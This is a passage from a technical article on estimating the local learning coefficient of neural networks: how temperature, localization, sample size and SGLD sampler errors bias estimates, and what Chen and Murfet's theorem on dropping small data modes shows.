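A sampler uses a Gaussian instead of a square, and Cai solves that case exactly. Let the Gaussian have radius h = 1/√γ and be centred on the crossing, and let z = 1/(8th⁴). Then

λ(t) = 1/2 + z(1 − K₁(z)/K₀(z))

where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, unrelated to the loss K. When th⁴ is large, this simplifies to

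λ(t) ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(16th⁴) − 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The correction depends on t and h only through th⁴, so doubling the radius has the same effect as multiplying t by 16. At t = 10⁴, the coefficient is 0.43 with a radius of 2 but only 0.18 with a radius of 0.1.

An exact identity in Cai's appendix shows how the radius affects the coefficient. The shortfall from 1/2 equals the mean of u² divided by 2h², so it measures how far the samples spread along an arm of the cross relative to how far the Gaussian allows. The samples gather around the crossing very slowly as t grows, and in a small Gaussian they still fill most of the available length at t = 10⁴.

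Cai also ran a sampler on this landscape, with t = 10⁴, h = 2 and the Gaussian slightly off centre, at (0.2, 0.2). Numerical integration gives a target of 0.4296 for the mean-based estimate and 0.4246 for the variance-based one. When given the true minimum loss, the mean-based estimator averaged 0.398 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.042. This average is within one standard deviation of the correct target, but comparing it with the limit of 1/2 would wrongly suggest that the sampler was faulty.

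The exact result also shows a weakness in extrapolating against 1/log t. That method relies on the approximation λ − (m − 1)/log t, which leaves out the constant log(16h⁴) − 0.577. With h = 2, perfect measurements of this landscape at t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁶ would give 0.429 and 0.447. A straight line through these points reaches 0.481 at 1/log t = 0. This is closer to 1/2 than either measurement, but it is off by 0.019 even with no sampling noise.

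The conversion between localization and resolution depends on the landscape. For a sum of quadratics, λ(t) depends on t/γ, so making γ ten times larger has the same effect as making t ten times smaller. For the crossing valleys, th⁴ equals t/γ², so the same change in γ has the same effect as making t a hundred times smaller. A network may have directions of both kinds, and then changing γ doesn't just move the measurement along one fixed curve.

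### Two separate low-loss regions

The coefficient can also fall as the scale gets finer. Suppose that the ball around w* contains an ordinary bowl in two parameters and, elsewhere, a narrow valley that is flat in one direction, with the same minimum loss in both. With constants chosen for convenience, their combined volume is

V(ε) = 0.01ε^(1/2) + ε

where the first term belongs to the valley and the second to the bowl. The slope is 0.95 at ε = 10⁻², 0.75 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.55 at 10⁻⁶. At ε = 10⁻² the bowl contains 91% of the low-loss volume, so the coefficient is close to the bowl's value of 1. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 divides the bowl's volume by 100 but the valley's by only 10. At 10⁻⁴ they are equal, and after that the valley dominates.

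For any volume of the form Σ c_kε^(λ_k), with positive constants c_k, the coefficient λ_V(ε) is the average of the exponents λ_k, weighted by each region's share of the volume. As ε shrinks, weight moves toward the smaller exponents, so λ_V falls or stays the same, and it approaches the smallest exponent as ε goes to zero. This is why the global learning coefficient is the minimum of the local ones, a standard result that Ferry and colleagues use to find the coefficient of a LoRA model.

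They also show that the point controlling the limit need not be the true solution. In their example, a rank-2 LoRA model fits a 3 × 3 update whose true rank is 1. The local coefficient is 3 both at the true update and at another point with equally low loss, but the multiplicity is 2 at the true update and 3 at the other point, so the other point controls the limit. Its advantage in free energy grows only like log log t, which is about 2.2 at t = 10⁴. Differences in the constant terms could easily outweigh this advantage at any practical scale.

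If the two regions have slightly different minimum losses, the coefficient can both rise and fall. Suppose the floor of the bowl is 0.0001 higher than the floor of the valley. The bowl then contributes ε − 0.0001 to the volume when ε is above 0.0001, and nothing below that. If we ignore the Gaussian, λ(t) is 0.96 at t = 1,000 and 0.99 at t = 5,000, but 0.61 at t = 30,000 and 0.50 at t = 100,000. It rises at first because every sample in the bowl has an extra loss of 0.0001, which is multiplied by t. It then falls because the samples leave the bowl. The volume slope λ_V changes more abruptly. It reaches 1.5 just above ε = 0.0001, which is higher than any two-parameter model can have in the limit, and drops to 0.5 just below.

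### Bounding the limit from a finite-scale estimate

Without further knowledge of the landscape, an estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the limiting coefficient. For example, an accurate sampler would return 0.96 at t = 10⁴ in the landscape with three curvatures, where the limit is 1.5, and also at t = 100 in the landscape with a bowl and a valley of equal minimum loss, where the limit is 0.5.

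If the loss is exactly quadratic and the Gaussian is centred on the minimum, every term of λ(t) rises with t, so each accurate estimate is a lower bound on the limiting coefficient. If the low-loss volume is a sum of pure powers of ε, each value of λ_V is an upper bound. Experimenters usually can't verify either condition for a neural network, and one network could easily have both weak curvatures and several low-loss regions.

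Fitting several temperatures doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Ferry and colleagues sample at 12 temperatures, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times Watanabe's recommended β = 1/log n, and estimate the coefficient from the temperatures within a factor of 4 of that value. A straight-line fit to the average loss gives a weighted average of the coefficient over this window, so the estimate depends on the window. Their improved method reduces this dependence by adding a quadratic term to the fit, but it is still meant to estimate the coefficient at β = 1/log n.

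A misleading plateau can also be very long. In the quartic example, shrinking a by a factor of 10 lengthens the plateau at 1/4 by a factor of 100 in t but leaves the limit at 1/2. Plateaus also end in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the learning capacity of their trained models levelled off at both small and large sample sizes, with a sharp transition between the two.

Counting the nonzero curvatures gives bounds on λ that don't depend on scale. If exactly r of the d curvatures at a minimum are nonzero, λ is at least r/2 and at most r/2 + (d − r)/4. The upper bound holds because the loss grows no faster than a fourth power in the directions without curvature. But using these bounds requires knowing which curvatures are exactly zero, and even a term as small as 10⁻⁹w² changes the count.

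In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. Ferry and colleagues computed the spectrum of the matrix that determines which weight changes affect a network's output. In their small ReLU network, the eigenvalues dropped abruptly to numerical zero, so the nonzero ones were easy to count. In their small transformer, the eigenvalues decreased gradually over many orders of magnitude, so the count would depend on the chosen cutoff.

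## What sample size, temperature and localization each contribute

In the solvable examples, we knew the loss function and could compute every integral. A measurement on a trained network uses the loss on n examples and an imperfect sampler. Errors attributed to "finite n" can come from four sources. The sample size n determines how far the empirical loss L_n departs from the population loss L. The product nβ sets the resolution t, the localization strength γ limits the region that the samples cover, and the sampler adds its own errors. More data narrows the gap between L_n and L but has no other effect unless the experimenter also changes the other settings.

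### How noise in the data enters

Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w*) be the empirical excess loss. Watanabe shows that at any fixed w near the minimum it has the form

K_n(w) = K(w) − ξ√(K(w)/n)

where ξ is a random number, typically of order 1, that depends on w and on the dataset. The noise shrinks toward the minimum, but more slowly than K does. It is about 10% of the excess loss where K = 100/n, and as large as the excess loss where K = 1/n. Below that level, the shape of L_n mostly reflects which examples happen to be in the dataset.

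The samples have a mean excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so a smaller β moves them up to losses where L_n is a better guide to L. For a regular model, Watanabe's formulas give the size of the effect. If we measure the excess loss from w*, the LLC estimate for large n is

λ̂ = d/2 − β × n(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ))

where ŵ is the parameter that minimizes L_n. The quantity n(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)) is the amount by which fitting the noise lowers the total training loss, and it averages d/2 when the model can reproduce the true distribution. The estimate therefore averages (d/2)(1 − β). At β = 1 this is zero, however many parameters the model has. At β = 1/log n with a million examples, it is 7% too low.

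Measuring from ŵ instead of w* removes this error in a regular model, and a well-trained checkpoint may well be closer to ŵ. But in a singular model, the total loss drops by much more than d/2 from w* to ŵ, and Watanabe warns against substituting ŵ for w*. A checkpoint near ŵ gives an estimate higher by β times that drop.

### Watanabe's choice of temperature

Noise fades if β goes to zero, and the resolution still goes to infinity if β shrinks more slowly than 1/n. Many choices satisfy both conditions. Watanabe chose β = 1/log n for a different purpose, to estimate the free energy from a single run. The average of nL_n over the tempered posterior falls as β rises, and its integral from β = 0 to β = 1 is exactly the free energy, so the average must equal the free energy at one value of β in between. Since the average is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ/β and the free energy is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ log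 n, that value is about 1/log n.

Watanabe's main theorem covers β = β_0/log n for any positive constant β_0. As n grows,

(mean of nL_n over the samples) = nL_n(w*) + λ/β + U_n√(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) is bounded in probability, like the last term of the free energy expansion. U_n is a random variable with mean zero that approaches a normal distribution, and its variance is below 1 if the model can reproduce the true distribution. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and multiplying by β gives the estimate:

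λ̂ = λ + U_n√(λβ/2) + O_p(β)

Both error terms vanish as β goes to zero. At β = 1 they have no factor that shrinks with n, so the noise stays of the same order as λ however much data we collect. The theorem doesn't strictly cover β = 1, because its proof expands in powers of √β, but the regular model above shows the problem. U_n depends on the dataset, not the sampler, so a longer run doesn't reduce it. For some models, including all regular ones, U_n is exactly zero.

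The fluctuation shrinks very slowly with n. With β = 1/log n and a U_n of 1, it has these sizes:

| n | β | nβ | Fluctuation if λ = 1/2 | Fluctuation if λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.109 | 1,090 | 0.165 | 1.65 |
| 10⁶ | 0.072 | 72,400 | 0.135 | 1.35 |
| 10⁸ | 0.054 | 5,430,000 | 0.116 | 1.16 |

Using ten thousand times more data reduces the fluctuation by only 29%. Relative to the coefficient, the fluctuation is a serious problem when the coefficient is 1/2 and a minor one when it is 50.

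*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) tested the variance-based estimator at β = 1/log n and β = 1 on a mixture of two normal distributions whose learning coefficient λ is 3/4. With 1,000 examples, the estimates at β = 1/log n averaged 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across datasets. At β = 1 they averaged 0.786, with a standard deviation of 0.272. Even with unlimited data, the β = 1 estimator converges to λ plus a term that depends on the model's fluctuations.

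Imai's simulations also show that averaging repeated estimates at the same settings reduces their scatter but not their offset. With 50 examples, single estimates at β = 1/log n had a mean of 0.835 and a standard deviation of 0.138. Averaging the estimates from 100 simulated datasets cut the standard deviation to 0.013 but left the mean at 0.835. The offset of 0.085 comes from the low resolution and from noise terms that don't average to zero.

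Imai argues that β_0 = 1 is also the best choice for estimating λ. The argument is not convincing, because Imai equates the temperature at which the average loss gives the free energy with the temperature at which it gives λ exactly, and the two need not be the same.

### More data at a fixed resolution

With a million examples, Watanabe's rule gives a resolution, nβ, of about 72,000. Experiments on transformers have used far smaller values, such as 1.77 in the bracket-string sweep described earlier. No sample size gives that value under Watanabe's rule, since n/log n is never below 2.72 for n above 1. An estimate of 1 means that the sampled losses average 0.56 above the checkpoint's loss at nβ = 1.77, but only 0.000014 above it at nβ = 72,000.

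A small t = nβ is useful in practice because it keeps the sampler stable. A Langevin step of size η is stable along a direction of curvature c only if η(tc + γ) < 2, so a larger t requires smaller steps. Where the loss is flat, only the Gaussian pulls the sampler back, and the chain needs about 1/(ηγ) steps to cover the available range. If c = γ = 1, the stability condition means that the chain needs at least 50 steps at t = 100 and 36,000 at t = 72,000.

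If t = nβ is held fixed while n grows, the estimate converges to λ(t) for the population loss, but gets no closer to λ. The sampled distribution depends on tL_n, which differs from tL by at most about t/√n, up to a random factor and a constant that doesn't matter. This difference vanishes as n grows, but t stays the same. In the landscape with curvatures of 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, the estimate at t = 100 converges to 0.54, while λ is 1.5.

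A small nβ doesn't always mean a large gap, because the steepness of the loss matters too. Watanabe estimated coefficients for reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose matrix is a product of two thinner ones, with only 500 examples and nβ of about 80 and 120. For a model of the correct rank, the estimates averaged 13.44, close to the theoretical coefficient of 13.5. The inputs had variance 9 and the output noise had variance 0.01, so an error of δ in one entry of the matrix adds 450δ² to the loss. The prior was very wide, with a standard deviation of 10 for each parameter. In a quadratic landscape the coefficient depends on tc/γ, which here is about 7 million. A gentler loss would make this ratio smaller at the same nβ, so the gap could be larger.

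### The region that localization selects

Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded parameter space, but the localizing Gaussian has unbounded support. *From Global to Local* acknowledges this mismatch and leaves open which region the samplers effectively cover.

The correct answer depends on both the centre and the width of the region. Cai ran a sampler on u²v² at t = 10,000 with Gaussians of different radii. The sampler started from a centre at (0.2, 0.2) instead of the crossing, as in the earlier runs on this landscape. The mean-based estimate was 1.73 at a radius of 0.05, 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.40 at 2.

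Integrating numerically over a Gaussian with that centre and radius gives a target of 1.80, so the estimate of 1.73 is not evidence of a sampler failure, even though the limiting coefficient is 1/2. For a radius of 0.1, the target is 0.52. Both estimates are within one standard deviation of their targets. With a radius of 0.05, the centre is four radii from each arm of the cross, so most samples stay on the slope between the arms. Cai attributes the irregular values at small radii partly to the step size and incomplete exploration, but the integrals already account for most of the irregularity. Centring the Gaussian of radius 0.1 on the crossing would give a target of 0.18, so moving the centre by 0.2 in each coordinate nearly triples the target.

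### Combining several temperatures

Running the sampler at two temperatures removes the need for a reference loss, because subtracting one average of nL_n from the other cancels the unknown nL_n(w*). Watanabe proves that this difference, divided by 1/β_1 − 1/β_2, converges to λ. As the two temperatures approach each other, the quotient becomes the variance-based estimator. When they are further apart, it is an average of the variance-based coefficient over the temperatures between them.

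Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, measured the trade-off on a mixture of two Poisson distributions with a learning coefficient of 0.75, using 750 examples. When β_0 was 1 in one run and 1.5 in the other, the estimates averaged 0.777 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Using 1 and 5 instead cut the standard deviation to 0.09 and left the average almost unchanged at 0.773. Using 1 and 1,000 did not reduce the standard deviation further and raised the average to 0.808. The variance-based estimator averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

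A version that needs less computation runs the sampler once and reweights the samples to approximate the second temperature, but it can be very inaccurate. On the mixture of normals, with 1,000 examples and β_0 of 1 and 1.1, Imai got an average of 1.43 by reweighting and 0.80 from two separate runs.

Unlike these methods, a regression of the estimates on 1/log(nβ) extrapolates beyond the resolutions used. Where the approximation λ(t) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t holds, the fitted line has intercept λ and slope −(m − 1).

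The slope is a useful check because the multiplicity m must be a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters. For the landscape with three curvatures, the exact coefficients at t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁶ are 0.96 and 1.25. A line through them has an intercept of 1.83, which is higher than the coefficient of any three-parameter model with a positive prior. Its slope is −8, which would imply a multiplicity of 9, also impossible with three parameters. The coefficient is rising because the loss is starting to confine more directions, and the formula doesn't describe this effect.

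For the crossing valleys with a radius of 2, the slope between the same two resolutions is −0.48, although the theory predicts −1. The formula has the right form, but the resolutions are too low for it to be accurate. In the quartic example with a tiny quadratic term, the check doesn't help because the estimates stay at 1/4 over the whole practical range. The line is flat, as it should be for m = 1, but its intercept is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

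The regression also magnifies random error. With measurements at t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁶, the intercept is three times the second estimate minus twice the first, so if the two estimates have independent errors of equal size, the intercept's error is 3.6 times as large. The method fails at very small nβ because 1/log(nβ) grows from 1.75 at nβ = 1.77 to infinity at nβ = 1.

Localization has to stay fixed during the sweep. An experimenter might tighten the Gaussian at high resolution to keep the sampler stable. But for the crossing valleys the coefficient depends on t/γ², so if γ grows in proportion to √t, every estimate has the same target. The estimates then plateau only because of how γ was varied, and the plateau's height gives no information about the limit.

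### Errors from the sampler

Cai's simplest test isolates the effect of the step size. The loss is u², t is 10,000 and the Gaussian is wide, so the correct mean-based and variance-based values are both 0.5 to within rounding. Each Langevin step multiplies u by about 1 − 2a, where a = ηt, and adds random noise. The resulting distribution has 1/(1 − a) times the intended variance. The mean excess loss grows by the same factor, and its variance by the square. Cai used a = 0.05, so a perfectly measured chain would give 0.5/0.95 = 0.5263 for the mean-based estimate and 0.5/0.95² = 0.5540 for the variance-based one. The measured mean-based estimate, using the exact loss, was 0.5275.

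These answers are wrong, whereas 1.80 for the off-centre Gaussian is correct for that landscape at that t and γ, and a better sampler would still give it. The error in 0.5263 comes from the step size, and the value moves toward 0.5 as the steps shrink. Cai likewise distinguishes changing t or the radius, which changes the target, from running a longer chain, which tests how well we have estimated it. An experimenter can therefore hold nβ and γ fixed, shorten the steps and lengthen the run. If the estimate changes substantially, the sampler was at fault.

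Shortening the steps without lengthening the run can make the estimate less accurate. On u²v² with the wide Gaussian, where the mean-based target is 0.43, Cai kept the run at 100,000 steps and varied a. At a = 0.0001 the estimate averaged 3.31, because the run was too short for the chain to lose its dependence on its starting point. At a = 0.05 it was 0.398. At a = 0.5 it was 0.520, which is close to the limiting coefficient of 1/2 only because the oversized steps had pushed it above the correct value.

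Noise in evaluating the loss also inflates variance-based estimates. Cai added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each loss evaluation and averaged 64 evaluations at every sampled parameter. The remaining noise has a variance of 0.002²/64, which the estimator multiplies by t², or 10⁸, to give 6.25. As a result, the raw variance-based estimate for u² was 6.83 instead of about 0.55. Reducing this contribution to 0.01 by averaging alone would take 40,000 evaluations per sampled parameter.

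Cai's correction uses the spread of the repeated evaluations to measure the noise and then subtracts it:

1. At each sampled parameter, evaluate the loss on N independent batches, and record their average and their sample variance s².

2. Compute the variance of those averages across the sampled parameters. It includes both real changes in the loss and leftover evaluation noise.

3. Subtract the mean of s²/N, which estimates the leftover noise, and multiply the result by t².

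For a given sampled path, the corrected estimate is unbiased if the evaluation batches are independent of the batches that drive the sampler. On u², the corrected estimate was 0.5755, with a standard deviation of 0.0355 over five runs, which is consistent with 0.5540, the value for the step size used. The correction removes the evaluation noise but not the step-size error.

Mean-based estimates avoid the t² factor but depend on the reference loss. When Cai used the lowest noisy loss along the path as the reference, the estimate for u² rose to 11.0, because the minimum of many noisy values is usually too low. *From Global to Local* subtracts the checkpoint's loss on a single batch. Any error in that loss is multiplied by nβ, so it matters far more when nβ is 72,000 than when it is 1.77.

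Occasional bad samples also distort the variance-based estimator more than one based on average losses, because their effect on the variance grows with the square of their distance from the rest. In one of Takio and Suzuki's runs on a model with a coefficient of 1.25, a faulty stretch of the chain led to a variance-based estimate of 4.07, while the average-loss estimator they propose gave 1.59.

### Benchmarks of local samplers

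We can't tell from existing convergence guarantees how well these samplers work on networks. *From Global to Local* explains that the guarantees generally require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for two or more layers. The paper therefore tests five samplers experimentally on deep linear networks with known learning coefficients and up to about 100 million parameters.

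Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD this happened only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. Two adaptive versions, which rescale the steps separately for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. The paper prefers the one with RMSProp scaling because it fails visibly when the steps are too large, with spikes in the loss and estimates far above d/2.

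The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at a network's less degenerate minima, but its estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at the less degenerate minima. Estimates at two points in the same network can therefore differ partly because the sampler's error differs between them.

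The benchmark compares each estimate with the limiting coefficient λ, but the correct target at a finite nβ is λ(t), which may be lower. Large steps tend to push estimates up, so if λ(t) is below λ, some step size will make the two errors cancel, as happened in Cai's run at a = 0.5. An average error of zero at one step size is therefore weak evidence of accurate sampling. Accuracy over a wide range of step sizes is much stronger evidence, because a cancellation would not persist as the steps changed. The adaptive samplers did best by this criterion.

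The same paper also tracked an attention head in a four-layer transformer during training, a case with no exact coefficient to compare against. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the steps were too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning.

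## Patterns in the data too small for the estimate to register

A language model's loss averages over many patterns in text, some so rare that they barely affect it. Chen and Murfet (2025) argue in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that LLC estimates at practical settings can't detect the smallest patterns, so an estimate describes the loss on a simplified version of the data. They prove a version of this for strongly localized samplers, assuming the model hardly responds to the patterns left out.

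### Splitting text into modes

A language model predicts a continuation y, usually the next token (a word or part of one), from a context x. We can arrange the true probabilities q(y | x) in a matrix with one column per context and one row per continuation. Chen and Murfet multiply each column by √q(x), so that common contexts count for more, and apply the singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms:

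√q(x) q(y | x) = Σ s_α u_α(y) v_α(x)

Each term, called a mode, pairs a pattern of continuations u_α with a pattern of contexts v_α. The patterns have unit length, and those of different modes are perpendicular. The singular value s_α is the size of the mode. Keeping the r largest modes gives the rank-r matrix closest to the original in squared error.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, work through a small example with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first context and a newline always follows the second. After the third, each has a probability of 1/2. The matrix has two modes, with singular values 1/√2 (0.71) and 1/√3 (0.58), which add up as follows:

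| Context | Larger mode (capital, newline) | Smaller mode (capital, newline) | q(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The larger mode gives the average continuation, and the smaller one distinguishes the contexts.

The simplest mode is an isolated pair, in which y always follows x and never follows anything else. Its singular value is the square root of its probability, so a pair that makes up one in 10,000 sequences has a singular value of 0.01.

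Chen and Murfet also computed modes from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that modes can match recognizable patterns. For contexts of two tokens, the seventh-largest mode consists almost entirely of the continuation "to", after contexts such as "in order" and "in response". Another mode consists mostly of closing brackets. They did not weight contexts by frequency here, so the ranking differs from the one used in the theory, and a mode's size mainly reflects how many distinct contexts share it. The "to" mode has a singular value of 46.18, about what 2,100 contexts that always continue with "to" would produce.

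### The loss on truncated data

Suppose we choose a cutoff χ and drop all smaller modes. What remains may include negative "probabilities". Chen and Murfet therefore define the effective true distribution q^(χ) as the closest genuine conditional distribution to q that uses only the retained modes, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training on it would give the truncated loss

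L^(χ)(w) = −Σ q(x) q^(χ)(y | x) log p(y | x, w)

A model can minimize the truncated loss without minimizing the full loss. In the full-stop example, dropping the smaller mode leaves each continuation with probability 1/2 after every context. A model that predicts these probabilities has a truncated loss of 0.693, the lowest possible. Its full loss is also 0.693, but a model that distinguished the contexts could reach 0.231.

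However, the definition of q^(χ) often fails. The probabilities after each context must add up to 1, and a combination of retained modes can satisfy this only if the entries of every dropped continuation pattern add up to zero. They do in the full-stop example, because the dropped pattern has equal and opposite entries for the two continuations. If the third context had a 70% chance of a capitalized word, they would not, and no conditional distribution would use only the larger mode. The entries also don't add up to zero when the dropped pattern comes from an isolated pair.

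Chen and Murfet mention a cruder alternative, which sets negative entries to zero and rescales the rest. This works in the 70% case but not for an isolated pair, because dropping the pair's mode leaves nothing to rescale. Their theorem still holds, since the proof works for any substitute distribution that meets the assumptions below. But the theorem's connection to modes then depends entirely on whether dropping small modes meets those assumptions.

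### What the model has to ignore

The theorem needs two assumptions, which must hold throughout a region that contains every sample:

1. The gradients of L and L^(χ) differ by less than a constant A. Chen and Murfet call this gradient-insensitivity.

2. The losses L and L^(χ) differ by less than a constant B. This is log-probability-insensitivity.

They summarize the case for the first assumption as "can't learn". A network has a limited capacity to memorize isolated pairs, so if the data contain more pairs than it can store, it may have almost no gradient toward the rest. They also cite work in cognitive science in which models learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a similar order in a small transformer, which learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer combinations, and only later started to form induction heads, the components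 that continue a repeated sequence. This supports the general picture but doesn't show how large A is.

The assumption could fail for patterns like induction. A single mechanism in the network can copy thousands of different repeated names, but the predictions it helps with are spread over many modes, including small ones for rare tokens. Dropping the small modes removes part of that mechanism's training signal, to which the model may respond strongly. A mode's size depends on how often its pattern occurs, which needn't match how easily the network can learn it. The assumption is also doubtful while a network is learning a pattern, because its gradient toward that pattern is large. The cutoff would have to be low enough to include the pattern, and there may be no clear gap below the pattern.

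Chen and Murfet argue that the second assumption is plausible. They suppose that every dropped mode is an isolated pair and that each token of text carries at least one bit of information, which makes long sequences very improbable. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the requirement on the model is then mild for contexts longer than 33 tokens. But the same suppositions make the dropped modes almost irrelevant. There can be at most 65,000 isolated pairs, one for each next token, and at a context length of 33 each has a probability of at most 2⁻³⁴. Together they account for at most about four sequences in a million, far fewer than the rare patterns in real text do.

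### The theorem and its proof

Let λ̂ be the estimate from a sampler that uses the full data, and λ̂^(χ) the estimate from the same sampler on data from the truncated distribution. With a constant step size, and ignoring terms that vanish as the dataset and batches grow, Chen and Murfet prove that with high probability

|λ̂ − λ̂^(χ)| < t²QA/(γ − tM) + 2tB

where t = nβ. Q bounds the slope of the loss in the region, and M bounds its curvature. The theorem requires tM < γ and sufficiently small steps.

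The proof compares two runs of SGLD that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same random noise:

1. At any given parameter, the two runs' gradients differ by less than A, up to batch noise. In a step of size η, this difference moves the runs apart by at most ηtA/2.

2. The runs soon reach different parameters, where the loss has different slopes. If their distance is D, this adds at most ηtMD/2 to it. The localizing Gaussian pulls both runs toward the same centre and reduces the distance by ηγD/2.

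3. If γ is larger than tM, the pull is stronger than the effect of curvature. The distance then never exceeds tA/(γ − tM).

4. Over that distance the loss changes by at most Q times as much. Multiplying by t, as the estimator does, gives the first term of the bound.

5. Replacing L by L^(χ) changes the average sampled loss by at most B, and the checkpoint's loss by at most B. Multiplying both by t gives the second term.

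The bound depends on the inverse temperature β through t. The second term is proportional to t, while the first grows faster than t² and becomes infinite as tM approaches γ. With γ = 300, M = 20 and Q = 10, the bound is 10A + 20B at t = 10 and 98A + 28B at t = 14. At t = 15 the theorem no longer applies.

There is no fixed singular value below which a mode stops mattering. A cutoff is low enough if the bound is negligible when A and B are computed after dropping every mode below it. If a pattern affects one token in 10,000 and dropping it changes the loss on that token by at most 5, it adds at most 0.0005 to B and at most 0.03 to the second term at t = 30. But a thousand such patterns, covering a tenth of all tokens, could add 30 to that term. Language has very many rare patterns, so modes that are negligible individually may matter together.

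### Whether real measurements meet the conditions

The curvature condition is strict. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the curvature M must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a trained image classifier with 270,000 parameters. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is still below 150.

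Other experiments with γ = 300 have used different values of nβ. Gordon and colleagues set it to 3 for Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, which allows curvatures up to 100. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* and *Embryology of a Language Model* set it to 30, which lowers the limit to 10. Watanabe's rule gives 72,000 for a million examples, which would lower the limit to 0.004.

The condition tM < γ also keeps the measurement far from the limiting coefficient in ordinary landscapes, because the Gaussian then confines the samples more tightly than the loss does in every direction. In the quadratic landscape discussed earlier, each direction contributes less than 1/4 to λ(t), compared with 1/2 in the limit, so the theorem covers only measurements that are less than half of the limiting coefficient.

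The theorem also requires batches large enough to make the gradient noise negligible, whereas Gordon and colleagues used batches of 16. Chen and Murfet acknowledge this weakness and suggest, without proof, that averaging over many steps has a similar effect. The proof also covers only plain SGLD, but Gordon and colleagues used an adaptive version, as did *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes only a sampler's output. It doesn't compare the low-loss volumes of L and L^(χ), or their limiting coefficients. Two almost indistinguishable losses, such as w⁴ and w⁴ + 10⁻⁹w², can have different limiting coefficients.

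The second assumption alone constrains the exact landscape. If we restrict the prior to the region where L and L^(χ) differ by less than B, the earlier bound on free energies applies, so the average of λ(t) between t and 2t differs between the two losses by less than 6tB. This requires no curvature condition or sampler. But the bound grows with t, so it gives no information about the limit either.

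### Temperature as a resolution control

Chen and Murfet draw two consequences from the theorem. The first is that the inverse temperature β controls which patterns can affect an estimate. If β increases, A and B must shrink to keep the bound the same, which means retaining more modes. In their example, rarer pairs of tokens start to count toward the estimated complexity as β rises.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the effect of dropped modes. This can show that small modes are undetectable at a low β, but not that they become detectable at a higher one, because a larger upper limit doesn't imply a larger effect. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes the resolution effect as proved but "not yet fully understood", so it compares estimates only within a single model at fixed settings.

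A calculation makes the first half plausible for real models without using the theorem. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models at nβ = 30. An estimate of 100 at this nβ means that the samples' average loss is 3.3 above the checkpoint's. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so an increase of 3.3 is a severe drop in ability. Few of the model's finer predictions are likely to remain accurate in such samples.

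Gordon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for the other half. They measured susceptibilities, which describe how the loss due to changes in one component of a network covaries with the loss on a particular token across the samples, and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities. For Pythia-14M, sampling at nβ = 3 gave 510 groups, and sampling from the Gaussian alone, at nβ = 0, gave 288. Opening and closing quotation marks formed separate groups only at nβ = 3. We would expect these results if a higher resolution revealed finer patterns, and they also show that the loss affects the samples even under strong localization. But they cover only two settings, one of which excludes the loss, and they concern susceptibilities, not LLC estimates.

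A direct test would compare estimates on full and truncated data over a range of temperatures. Chen and Murfet report no such experiment and no measurements of A or B. Gordon and colleagues note that the true modes are unknown for natural text, because computing them requires the full distribution q(y | x). An artificial language with known probabilities would avoid this problem.

### Estimates at parameters that are not minima

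The second consequence is a possible explanation for why estimates of the local learning coefficient are stable during training. The coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, and checkpoints of a language model are rarely at one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) nevertheless found stable estimates throughout training, and speculated that the estimator might be measuring a different function, one for which the checkpoint is a critical point. Chen and Murfet propose L^(χ) as that function. If it includes only the patterns the model has already learned, a checkpoint could plausibly minimize it while the full loss still slopes downward toward patterns not yet learned. They say this doesn't completely explain the stable estimates.

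The theorem's assumptions nearly rule out such a slope. If a checkpoint minimizes L^(χ) in the interior of the region, the gradient of L^(χ) is zero there, so the gradient of the full loss must be smaller than A. The checkpoint's full loss can be at most 2B above the lowest in the region. When A and B are small enough for a useful bound, the checkpoint is nearly a minimum of the full loss too, at least where the sampler can reach.

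In the full-stop example, a model with one adjustable score that sets the same prediction for all three contexts satisfies both assumptions exactly, because the two losses and their gradients are the same. Predicting 1/2 everywhere minimizes the truncated loss, and it also minimizes the full loss among the predictions this model can make. If the model instead has a separate score for each context, the full loss has a gradient of length 0.24 at the same prediction, so A must be larger than 0.24. The truncated loss differs usefully from the full loss only in this second model, where the assumption is weaker.

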